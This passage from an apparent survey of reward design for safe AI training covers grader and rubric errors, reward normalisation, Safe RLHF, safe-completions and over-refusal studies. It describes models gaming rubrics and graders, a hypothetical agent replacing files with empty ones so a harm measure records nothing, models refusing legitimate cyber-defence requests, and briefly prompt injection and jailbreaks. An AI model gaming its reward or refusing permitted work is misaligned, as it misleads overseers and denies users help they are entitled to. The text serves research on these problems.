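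With the weak grader, the reward rose quickly, but the score from the three checkers improved much less and then levelled off. On the medical questions, the checkers unanimously rejected 39% of newly earned credit near the start of training and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The strong grader made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but of the same kinds. Both graders accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims the answer never made, and accepted points that were only roughly on topic. If a criterion required an agent to find a backup and confirm that it opens, a grader with these faults might give full credit for only finding it.

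Better grading did not fix the rubrics themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the same three models to judge answers from before and after training with the strong grader. With the medical rubrics, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions, but without the rubrics they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were about 1 point more complete than the original's, but 0.85 points less factually correct and 2.9 points less concise.

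The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to being correct or avoiding something bad. Mahmoud and colleagues think this imbalance may explain the decline. A rubric can list the facts and disclaimers that should appear, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead someone. They point out that a model can satisfy many of the safety criteria by adding a standard disclaimer. Their evidence is correlational, and they trained only one model per condition. They suggest testing the explanation by changing the weights or adding criteria for specific faults.

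The best fix is to have a program measure the effect directly wherever possible. In the disk-space example, the program that calculates the reward could try to open the backup and ignore the agent's log. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) likewise uses ordinary programs to check criteria wherever possible. When a language model has to judge a criterion, it sees only the evidence needed for that criterion, so the model being trained has fewer ways to influence the judge.

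Many protective effects have no such test. Song and colleagues based their distress ratings on the simulated patient's behaviour instead of asking another model to judge each turn. This saves computation and removes one source of error, but crying and covering the ears are only signs of distress, and a patient too frightened to react might receive a better rating. An agent that declines every job also gets a perfect score if the measure counts only harm, which leads to the over-refusal covered in the next section.

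### Harm too rare for training to notice

Measuring the effect also has a drawback, because serious harm is rare. At the 5% risk in the disk-space example, 16 unchecked deletions have a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of doing no damage. In that case, the training reward reflects only the efficiency lost by checking.

When harm does occur, the group-comparison algorithm from the first section, known as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), can hide how bad it was, because it usually divides by the spread of rewards. Suppose 16 attempts earn the same reward, except that one loses P points for destroying a file. That attempt pulls the average down by P/16. It is therefore 15P/16 below the average, and each of the others is P/16 above it. The spread, or standard deviation, is

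√((1/16) × (15P/16)² + (15/16) × (P/16)²) = √15 × P/16

Dividing the bad attempt's gap by this spread gives

−(15P/16) ÷ (√15 × P/16) = −√15 ≈ −3.9

The penalty P cancels out, so an attempt that deletes a draft and one that deletes a hospital's records would get the same score of −3.9, and each of the other attempts would get about +0.26. Programs that use the sample standard deviation give −3.75 instead of −3.9. The limit grows slowly with group size. A score in a group of n attempts can be at most √(n − 1) below zero, so reaching −10 would take 101 attempts.

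Because of this cap, if eight of the 16 attempts check for a backup and eight do not, training discourages checking on average, whatever the penalty, as it did with the smaller groups in the first section. One remedy is to subtract the group average but not divide by the spread. Training then favours checking on average if the penalty is above 20, the same threshold as in the weighted sum. But *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that this change can make training unstable. In that study, a small model was trained to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. With standard GRPO, the model produced the right format 76% of the time, but without the division it never learned the format.

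The GDPO paper proposes normalising each reward separately before adding the results. Its example compares two attempts at a task with two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If one attempt earns neither reward, GRPO gives the other the same normalised score, 0.71, whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that adding rewards before normalising them loses information about the trade-offs between them.

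*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes two related problems with adding rewards together before normalizing them. The reward with the largest scale dominates the total, and rewards that move in opposite directions can nearly cancel. When they cancel, the totals vary little, and normalizing them magnifies noise. Protection and efficiency rewards often move in opposite directions. If a check earns 1.01 points for protection and loses 1 point for efficiency, the 0.01-point difference can produce a full-sized update.

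Normalising the rewards separately still caps how much a rare harm can count. A single disaster among 16 attempts scores −3.9 on the normalised harm reward, however large the penalty. But GDPO applies its weights after normalising, so developers can make the harm reward count for more. With the even split above, training favours checking on average once the weight on harm is about 11 times the weight on efficiency. If the risk falls from 5% to 0.5%, the ratio has to be about 98. The weight, rather than the size of the loss, determines how much harm counts, so losing a draft counts the same as losing hospital records unless developers give them separate rewards.

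Reward weights don't always work as intended, either. Liu and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly and in at most 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short was much easier to learn than getting them right, and early in training one model learned to stay within the limit while becoming less accurate. In a larger model, cutting the weight on length to three-quarters or half had little effect on how often it exceeded the limit.

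Rewarding a short answer only if it was also correct raised accuracy under GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7% on AIME, a set of competition problems, although the share of overlong answers also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A developer could apply the same idea to protection by rewarding speed only if the agent has checked for a backup. Rewarding speed only if no file was lost would help less, because most careless attempts lose no files and would still receive the reward.

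Liu and colleagues tested accuracy, formatting and length, not harm to people. The experiment by Song and colleagues is more relevant because it used a safety judge to check for serious violations, such as encouraging something dangerous or pressuring an increasingly upset patient. If the judge found one, the whole conversation received a fixed negative score instead of its normalised one. Developers set this score after normalisation, so the cap doesn't apply to it. All the models in the table started from the same 9-billion-parameter model.

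| Training method | Care quality (0–1) | Conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the fixed safety score | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| GDPO with ranks and turn-by-turn rewards | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| All of these together | 0.82 | 2.1% |

The fixed score accounts for most of the improvement in safety. Used alone, it slightly lowered the quality of care, which Song and colleagues attribute to greater caution. The turn-by-turn rewards and ranks more than made up for this. The researchers used ranks because the distress rating often stays the same, and a single unusual attempt can then give all the tied ones a misleading score. Ranks alone would penalize a rare disaster too lightly, since one disaster among 16 otherwise equal attempts would score only −1. The patients were simulated and a language model judged the violations, so these rates may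 not carry over to real care.

Even a well-placed penalty for harm affects training only when harm occurs. Developers can make harm more common in a simulation. If half of all unchecked deletions destroyed an only copy, the chance that eight of them would all be harmless would fall from 66% to 0.4%. Developers would also have to divide the penalty by ten to keep the average loss the same. An agent trained this way might still treat every computer as if half its files had no backup. Penalising each unchecked deletion is simpler, but it works well only if unchecked deletions are a good measure of the harm that matters.

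### Errors that grow under optimisation

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in 1975, is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Optimising for a measure also favours errors in it. Suppose each policy's measured safety is its true safety plus a random error, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If developers pick the policy with the best measurement out of ten, it will appear about 2.2 points safer than average, but half of that difference is error. If they pick the best of a thousand, it will appear 4.6 points safer, and the error will grow from 1.1 to 2.3 points.

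True safety still improves in this calculation, but it can fall if a few policies have much larger errors than the rest, because a longer search is more likely to find those policies. Suppose the measure of harm counts files that disappear from the user's folders without a backup. An agent could free disk space by replacing each file with an empty one of the same name. The user would lose the files' contents, but the measure would record no harm. A policy that deletes files at random would hardly ever do this, so the measure could look accurate until training began to reward the harm it misses.

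Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. The reward used in training is a proxy for the true reward, which reflects what people want. The two are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's average return. Switching from π to π′ then improves the score but makes the real result worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and no increase in its return can reduce the true return.

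One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a higher score never means fewer clean rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the latter.

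An agent can game a flat penalty for unchecked deletions if some files are riskier to delete than others. Suppose 20% of photos and 1% of cached files are the only copy. An agent that deletes one photo without checking gets a smaller penalty than one that deletes three cached files without checking, but it loses 0.2 files on average, compared with 0.03 for the other agent.

Skalse and colleagues prove that unhackable proxies are very rare when the agent can choose any policy, including one that acts partly at random. Either the proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards must give every policy the same return. A policy's return is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy earns it. Outside these two cases, some small change in these frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. If the agent can choose only from a finite set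 of policies, some less trivial unhackable pairs of proxy and true reward always exist.

This result shows that training on a proxy could go wrong, but not that it will. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which training on deliberately flawed rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They conclude that developers should treat a learned reward as an aid to training, not as a full statement of what they want.

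*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the definition is too strict, since almost every useful proxy fails it. The paper instead requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the model before training. This requirement excludes measures that were never reasonable. Reward hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. By this standard, a flat penalty that makes the disk-space agent somewhat safer is acceptable even if a better penalty exists. The penalty has been hacked if it leads the agent to empty files instead of deleting them.

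*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a faulty reward and proves, under its assumptions, that the corrected reward is not hackable in this sense. This guarantees only that the agent will do no worse than the reference policy, so if that policy rarely checks for backups, the agent may too.

Another proposed fix is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, for example by taking the lowest. With the lowest score, an action is overrated only if every model overrates it. So far, ensembles have reduced the problem only slightly, and they need more computing power. The results from Mahmoud and colleagues may partly explain why. Their weak and strong graders made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, so adding similar graders may not catch many of those mistakes. Even the three leading models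 ranked the worse answers higher when they followed an incomplete rubric. An ensemble works best if its members measure harm in different ways. For example, one could count missing files and another could try to open the remaining ones.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model cannot rely on a template that satisfies the same criteria every time. When the rubric was fixed, an independent quality score rose and then fell during training, while the training reward kept improving. Dropout makes a known rubric harder to exploit, but it still doesn't penalise harms that the full rubric leaves out. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a test environment in which researchers can give a grader known biases and watch how a model learns to exploit them. This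 should make fixes easier to compare, because the researchers know in advance which errors to look for.

Stopping training early can also help if developers can tell when the true score has peaked. The training reward doesn't show this, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that it kept rising until the end or close to it in the experiments with the weak grader. They propose comparing how likely the model is to produce a set of answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. The gap narrows as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In all four main training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the best score from the independent checkers. But this measures how well the model has learned the rubric, so it would not reveal a danger that the rubric leaves out.

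Constrained optimisation has the same weakness. Suppose developers set a 1% limit on lost files, and the agent learns to replace files with empty ones. The measured harm is zero, so the Lagrange multiplier falls to zero and training no longer discourages the damage. A stricter limit would not help, because the agent would appear to meet that too. Developers need a separate measure that is not used in the reward, such as asking users whether a random sample of their files still opens. If they later add that measure to the reward, the agent may learn to exploit its errors too, and they will need another one.

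## Helpfulness and harmlessness in training from human feedback

Developers train chat models to be both helpful and harmless, because a model that refused every request would avoid harm without helping anyone. Helpfulness means giving users what they need, and harmlessness means not giving answers that could hurt the user or anyone else. Helpfulness corresponds to the efficiency reward, and harmlessness to the protective reward. Too much weight on harmlessness leads to over-refusal, in which a model declines a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one.

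Suppose someone asks how burglars get past a common type of door lock. The model can refuse, describe the lock's weakness in general terms and suggest a better lock, or give full instructions for opening it. The table lists made-up scores from 0 to 1 for the helpfulness and safety of each response.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
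| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 0.95 | 1.55 | 0.57 |
| Full compliance | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.20 |

The partial answer ranks first whether developers add the scores or multiply them. If the model never produces a partial answer, full compliance ranks first under both methods. Developers could instead reject any response with a safety score below 0.5 and choose the most helpful of the rest. They would still choose the partial answer if the model produced one, but otherwise they would choose the refusal.

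Including the partial answer also makes the outcome less sensitive to the choice of weight. If the total is helpfulness plus w times safety, the partial answer scores highest for any w between about 0.53 and 10. Without it, the top response switches from full compliance to refusal at w = 1.125, so a small error in the weight can reverse the model's behaviour.

### Early methods

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a single reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Some crowdworkers asked for help and chose the better response. Others tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response, which training treated as the worse one. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did worse than chance on the other, but one trained on a mixture learned both. The balance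 between helpfulness and harmlessness depended on the mixture of data, and a low score could mean either that a response was dangerous or that it was merely unhelpful.

Meta trained two reward models for its Llama 2 chat models (2023) and switched between them:

score = safety score, if the prompt is tagged as safety-related or the safety score is below 0.15

score = helpfulness score otherwise

In the door-lock example, the partial answer never wins under this rule. If the prompt is tagged, only safety counts, and the refusal wins by 1.0 to 0.95. If it isn't, only helpfulness counts, because all three responses have safety scores above 0.15, and full compliance wins.

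OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) added safety terms to an ordinary helpfulness score:

total = helpfulness score + Σ wᵢφᵢ

Each φᵢ is a language model's estimate of whether the response fits a short description, such as "contains an apology" or "judges the user". Developers decide which type of response each kind of request should get, then fit the weights wᵢ so that the desired type scores highest. OpenAI measured the result with a score that falls if a model gives unsafe answers or refuses safe requests. The rule-based method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. The method gives developers detailed control, but it depends on sorting requests correctly.

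### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness before training began. Crowdworkers first checked each response against a list of 14 kinds of harm, marking it safe if it posed no risk of any of them and harmful otherwise. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed answer to a question about becoming a serial killer could rank higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness.

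The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harm labels trained a second model, called a cost model. Comparisons alone reveal only differences between scores, as explained in the first section, so they cannot show where safety begins. The safe and harmful marks supply that point. For each pair, training the cost model C minimises

−log σ(C(worse) − C(better)) − log σ(m₁ × C(worse)) − log σ(m₂ × C(better))

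where "worse" is the more harmful response, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and each m is +1 for a response marked harmful and −1 for one marked safe. The first term teaches the model to rank the pair. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. Guaranteeing this for every possible response is difficult, so they limited the average cost instead:

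maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

Here d sets how strict the limit is. A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the weight on cost during training.

The researchers began with Alpaca-7B, a small model that could follow instructions but often gave harmful answers. In each of three rounds, they collected new responses and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the chat model. From the second round on, they also attacked the current model and added the prompts that exposed its weaknesses.

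Dai and colleagues found large improvements in both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo score, a rating based on wins and losses, was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, leads of that size mean winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. Comparisons by GPT-4 gave similar results, with gains of 245 and 268 points. Alpaca-7B was easy to improve on, though, so these figures are weak evidence about whether Safe RLHF is better than other kinds of safety training.

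In the first of two further experiments on that question, Dai and colleagues collected new labels for the first-round responses, this time asking for one overall preference. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for separate judgements of helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Ordinary RLHF on the overall preferences made the model much more helpful but improved harmlessness far less than Safe RLHF did.

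The second experiment replaced the adaptive multiplier with a fixed weight ν:

reward = R − ν × C

Dai and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two smallest and three largest improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF still did better on both in GPT-4's evaluations.

It is a little surprising that one run with an adaptive multiplier did better than runs with seven fixed weights, because the multiplier is itself just a weight once it settles. A fixed weight of the same size should, in principle, lead to an equally good policy. Perhaps none of the seven weights was close enough to the right value. Or changing the weight during training may have helped, by penalizing harm more heavily while the model was still harmful and less heavily later. The experiment doesn't distinguish between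 these explanations.

### Objections to the cost model and the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that rankings can distort the cost model. Even when both responses in a pair are safe, the ranking pushes one towards a higher cost. Five responses to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safe-or-harmful labels, and the imbalance grows as responses are added. Their calculation shows that five responses are enough for a safe one to end up with a positive cost.

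Pandit and colleagues also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to alarming words. In one example, a novelist asked how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response said to call a locksmith or wait. The cost model scored that response as clearly unsafe. In a larger test, they collected 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF model. Human experts confirmed that at least 714 were safe, but the original cost model had accepted only 94 of the 1,000. Dai and colleagues had reported at least 84% accuracy for their cost models on their own test data, so the model may work badly on new kinds of prompts. The two teams may also have drawn the line between safe and harmful differently.

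Pandit and colleagues dropped the rankings and trained a classifier on 2,500 responses marked safe or unsafe. Dai and colleagues had also tried a classifier, but it improved harmlessness much less than their cost model did. The quality of the examples may therefore matter more than the type of model.

The new method also uses a fixed penalty, which applies only above the limit:

maximise average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − limit)

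In the earlier disk-space example, where the user accepts a 1% chance of losing an only copy, the best policy for any λ above 20 would be to check exactly 80% of the time. Checking more often would not reduce the penalty, which is already zero at that rate. The multiplier no longer has to change during training.

The penalty also bounds how far the best policy can exceed the limit. Suppose average rewards lie between 0 and R. Exceeding the limit by v gains at most R but incurs a penalty of λv, so the best policy never exceeds the limit by more than R/λ. If R is 10, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.01 requires a λ of 1,000. Pandit and colleagues used a moderate λ chosen by experiment, so the bound may be loose.

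Despite its name, the method does not certify individual responses. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that it enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", and Safe RLHF has the same limitation. A model can therefore mix risky and safe behaviour, like the coin-tossing agent in an earlier section. If the door-lock example requires an average safety score of at least 0.5, the model can give full instructions 60% of the time and the partial answer otherwise, which raises its average helpfulness from 0.6 to 0.84.

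In human comparisons with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, the new method won 59% of the time on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, counting ties as half a win. Pandit and colleagues also tested both methods on 120 new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, and report 106 safe responses for the new method and 22 for Safe RLHF. The human comparisons are better evidence because the jailbreak counts come from the new method's own cost model.

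### Adjusting the balance

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, applied the constrained approach to models that take images as well as text. They found that the ordinary multiplier could rise so far that the model collapsed, so they capped it. During training, the multiplier climbed quickly to the cap, swung up and down as the model approached the constraint's limit, and then fell to zero.

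They also compared adaptive and fixed multipliers on Qwen2-VL-7B. With a fixed multiplier, the result depended heavily on its value, and extreme values produced gibberish. The model trained with an adaptive multiplier won about 70% of comparisons with the original model on both helpfulness and safety, whatever the multiplier's starting value. This agrees with the result from Dai and colleagues, and it again relies on a GPT model as the judge.

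The balanced model was less safe than another model, Llava-1.5-7B, that Ji and colleagues trained only for safety. The safety-only model won 95.7% of safety comparisons with the original on their own test set. The balanced model, trained with Safe RLHF-V, won 57.9% on safety and 77.0% on helpfulness.

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, put off the choice of weights until after training. They trained four copies of a model to be helpful, unhelpful, harmless or harmful. Subtracting the unhelpful model's parameters from the helpful model's gives a vector φ that represents the change towards helpfulness. The other two models give a vector for harmlessness. The final model is

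θ = θ_base + η_help × φ_help + η_harmless × φ_harmless

where θ stands for a model's parameters. Anyone who has the vectors can change the two weights η in seconds without retraining. (They could also make η_harmless negative, which produces a more harmful model, so a company would presumably not offer this control to the public.)

People ranked responses from four methods. Liang and colleagues separately measured how often each model refused harmless factual questions. Reward Soup averages the parameters of models trained individually for helpfulness and harmlessness, and BFPO trains on one ranking that combines both aims.

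| Method | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 38.4% | 58.6% | 18.9% |
| Safe RLHF | 31.8% | 55.0% | 21.2% |
| BFPO | 52.3% | 34.1% | 6.5% |
| Preference vectors | 77.5% | 52.2% | 10.1% |

The model with preference vectors scored a few points lower on harmlessness than the one trained with Safe RLHF, but it refused half as many harmless questions and was much more helpful. The human study used only about 100 questions, so small differences in the win rates mean little.

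Liang and colleagues normally trained the four copies with direct preference optimisation, which uses comparisons without a separate reward model. When they used reinforcement learning with reward models instead, the resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored higher on automatic measures of both aims, but it refused 69.8% of the harmless questions, up from 10.1%. The automatic scores came from different prompts and did not reveal this problem, so developers need to test for over-refusal directly.

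Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the model's parameters unchanged. Their method, LARA, can sample several responses to each prompt and return the one with the highest value of

r − λc

where r is the helpfulness score and c is the cost. To set λ, it uses a small set of practice prompts. A larger λ always lowers the expected cost, or leaves it the same, so a simple search can find the smallest value that meets the limit. For the Llama model they tested, this was 0.6. Larger values reduced helpfulness for little further gain in safety.

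Changing the limit takes little compute with LARA, though the right λ may change if real users' questions differ from those in the practice set. LARA also limits only the average harmfulness of responses. Chittepu and colleagues found that Safe RLHF still gave the best balance of the methods they tested, so choosing among an existing model's responses did not fully replace training.

The evaluation by Chittepu and colleagues also raises a problem for several of the studies above. They scored responses for helpfulness and harmlessness using separate reward and cost models, and also asked GPT-4o-mini to rate both. The correlation between the two scores was 0.13 for the separate models but 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini. Changing λ clearly affected the separate models' scores but barely affected GPT-4o-mini's ratings. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini tends to merge helpfulness and harmlessness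 into general quality. That is plausible, but the separate models came from the Safe RLHF project and resemble the scores that LARA optimises, so they may exaggerate LARA's effect. Human ratings would help settle this.

### Safe-completions

The methods so far mostly change how training weighs helpfulness against harm. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, 2025) also changed what OpenAI's models learned to do with a doubtful request. Earlier training taught the models to judge whether a prompt deserved an answer, then either comply fully or refuse. Yuan and colleagues describe how this failed with two requests for the same calculations about setting off fireworks material from a distance. The o3 model fully answered the request worded like a technical exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious, although answering either would have been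 equally useful to someone planning harm.

Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. OpenAI used it for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. The first stage teaches the model to choose between answering directly, giving general information without practical details, and refusing with an explanation and alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, one score measures how well the response follows OpenAI's content policy and another measures helpfulness. Both range from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

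reward = helpfulness × safety

A severe violation has a safety score of 0, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. Because the scores are multiplied, extra safety also adds more reward when a response is more helpful. Raising the safety score by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the reward of a very helpful response (0.9), but only 0.01 to that of a nearly useless one (0.1). The model therefore has little incentive to give an empty refusal.

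The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as explaining a danger or suggesting a lawful alternative. In the door-lock example without the partial answer, full compliance scores 0.2 overall and a bare refusal scores 0.1. If the refusal also recommends a locksmith and its helpfulness rises to 0.3, its overall score is also 0.3, higher than that of full compliance.

Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly adhering to the safety policy, but multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores lets greater helpfulness make up for lower safety. A fully helpful response with a safety score of 0.5 receives a higher reward than a perfectly safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.45. Developers who want a firm limit would have to give every unacceptable response a safety score of zero or set a separate minimum safety score.

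The researchers first compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects and sorted them by the user's apparent intent. The model trained on safe-completions was safer when the intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests about crime. Its safe responses were also more helpful. The largest gain, more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4, was on malicious prompts. The model may not have given people more of what they asked for, though, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a response with safety advice scores 2.

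People also compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illegal activities, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied. GPT-5 did better than o3 by similar margins, but those two models differed in many other ways.

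The new models' mistakes tended to be less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a language model judged 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Binary labels would not show this improvement, because a vague hint and a detailed recipe would both be labeled unsafe.

The controlled comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores. The safe-completion model also learned from different examples of good answers, and it could earn reward for partial help. In the door-lock example, adding the scores would have led to the same answer, so those other changes may have mattered more than multiplying the scores.

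Others besides OpenAI have moved away from bare refusals. Yuan and colleagues note that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it reported a preference for responses that are both more helpful and within policy. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to explain refusals and offer safer alternatives. Its own, more conservative approach keeps the boundary between answering and refusing but makes the refusals more constructive.

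### Measuring over-refusal

A test with only harmful requests can't detect over-refusal, so researchers have built tests with legitimate requests that look dangerous. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording and 200 harmful ones. OR-Bench measures only over-refusal, while FORTRESS also measures how often attackers get past a model's safeguards.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The requests were all legitimate and came from people who needed help quickly. The researchers, most of whom work at Scale AI, tested three models from 2024, so the refusal rates may not apply to current models.

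The models refused 12.2% of requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The rates also varied widely by task.

| Task | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

System hardening means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack. The figures include polite deflections and vague advice as well as outright refusals. Scale's own summary, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), describes the 12.2% as "outright refusal", but the paper's method section shows that it includes all three.

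The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of those that did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to treat claims of authorisation as a trick, because attackers often make them.

The evidence about authorisation is weaker than it looks. Students may have claimed authorisation mainly when a request already sounded dangerous. When the researchers rewrote refused requests to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But if they retried only the refused requests, some would probably have succeeded even without rewriting. Requests with both alarming words and a claim of authorisation had a reported refusal rate of 50%, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten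 such requests.

The models seem to refuse requests whose general meaning is close to harmful content, and defenders often have to discuss the same subjects as attackers. Banning fewer words would therefore probably not solve the problem. A program that used only the presence of alarming words or a claim of authorisation predicted refusals little better than chance. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random refused request above a random accepted one, was 0.572. A program that used a numerical representation of the whole request reached 0.827.

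This study measures only one side of the trade-off, since a model that never refused would get a perfect score. XSTest covers both sides by including harmless and harmful prompts. Human judges used by Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF model correctly answered 221 of the harmless prompts and correctly refused 179 of the harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues' own model did better on both, with 225 correct answers and 191 correct refusals.

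### How much of the conflict comes from the labels

The XSTest result suggests that better training can improve both helpfulness and safety, so the two are not always in direct conflict. The safe-completions result suggests the same, because the new model was safer on ambiguous prompts and gave more helpful answers.

More detailed labels help too. Ji and colleagues trained one filter on labels of safe or harmful, and another on labels that also graded harm as minor, moderate or severe. With the graded labels, the share of safe content wrongly flagged fell from 47% to 20%, and overall accuracy rose from 78% to 85%. Dai and colleagues' finding that people agree more when they judge helpfulness and safety separately also supports using more detailed labels, because single labels mix people's inconsistent trade-offs into the training data.

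But some conflict would remain even with perfect labels. An attacker and a defender can send exactly the same message, and the model can't give them different answers if the message is all it has. Suppose full instructions are worth 1 point to a legitimate user and do 50 points of harm when an attacker gets them. A partial answer is worth 0.6 points to the legitimate user and lets an attacker do only 2 points of harm. If p is the share of people sending the message who are attackers, the average values are

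full answer: (1 − p) − 50p

partial answer: 0.6 × (1 − p) − 2p

refusal: 0

The full answer is best if fewer than about 0.8% of the senders are attackers, the partial answer is best between about 0.8% and 23%, and refusal is best above that. If 10% are attackers, for example, the full answer loses 4.1 points on average, while the partial answer gains 0.34.

If the model could only comply or refuse, it would have to refuse whenever attackers made up more than about 2% of senders. Allowing partial answers lets it help many more people, but each legitimate user still gets 0.4 points less than they could safely have had. Scoring the response better would not change that.

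Reducing this loss takes more information about who is asking. Campbell and colleagues want systems to treat authorisation as a separate signal instead of relying on a sentence that anyone can type. If a company's login system confirmed that the request came from its security team, p could fall far enough for the full answer to be best. An attacker who stole an employee's account would benefit from the same confirmation, so the login system would also have to make such theft rare.

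## Agents that use tools

An agent can do harm directly, because a tool call can delete a file, send a message or spend money, whereas a chat model's bad answer usually does harm only if someone acts on it. The risk also grows with each step. If each of 20 steps independently has a 1% chance of damaging something, the chance of damage over the whole rollout is about 18%.

Some of these steps are irreversible, so it matters when an agent stops. Suppose the disk-space agent has to delete 100 files and notices after deleting 60 that none of the 100 has a backup. If it then stops and explains why, its final message may look just like one from an agent that declined at the start, but 60 files are gone. Stopping midway can also do damage, since an agent that gives up halfway through moving a database may leave neither copy usable.

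*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. One agent might follow those instructions as far as a login page before stopping, while another refuses immediately. A score based on how the rollout ended could be the same for both. The paper also notes that models that refuse harmful requests in chat often comply when the same request arrives as a task with tools, so the training described in the previous section is not enough for agents.

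### When the fewest calls set the standard

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, judge tool use by the same standard as OTC-PO, the fewest calls in any successful rollout for the task:

tool score = exp(−α × |calls − fewest successful calls|)

The number α sets how quickly the score falls. Training keeps the lowest number found so far, so the standard can only become stricter.

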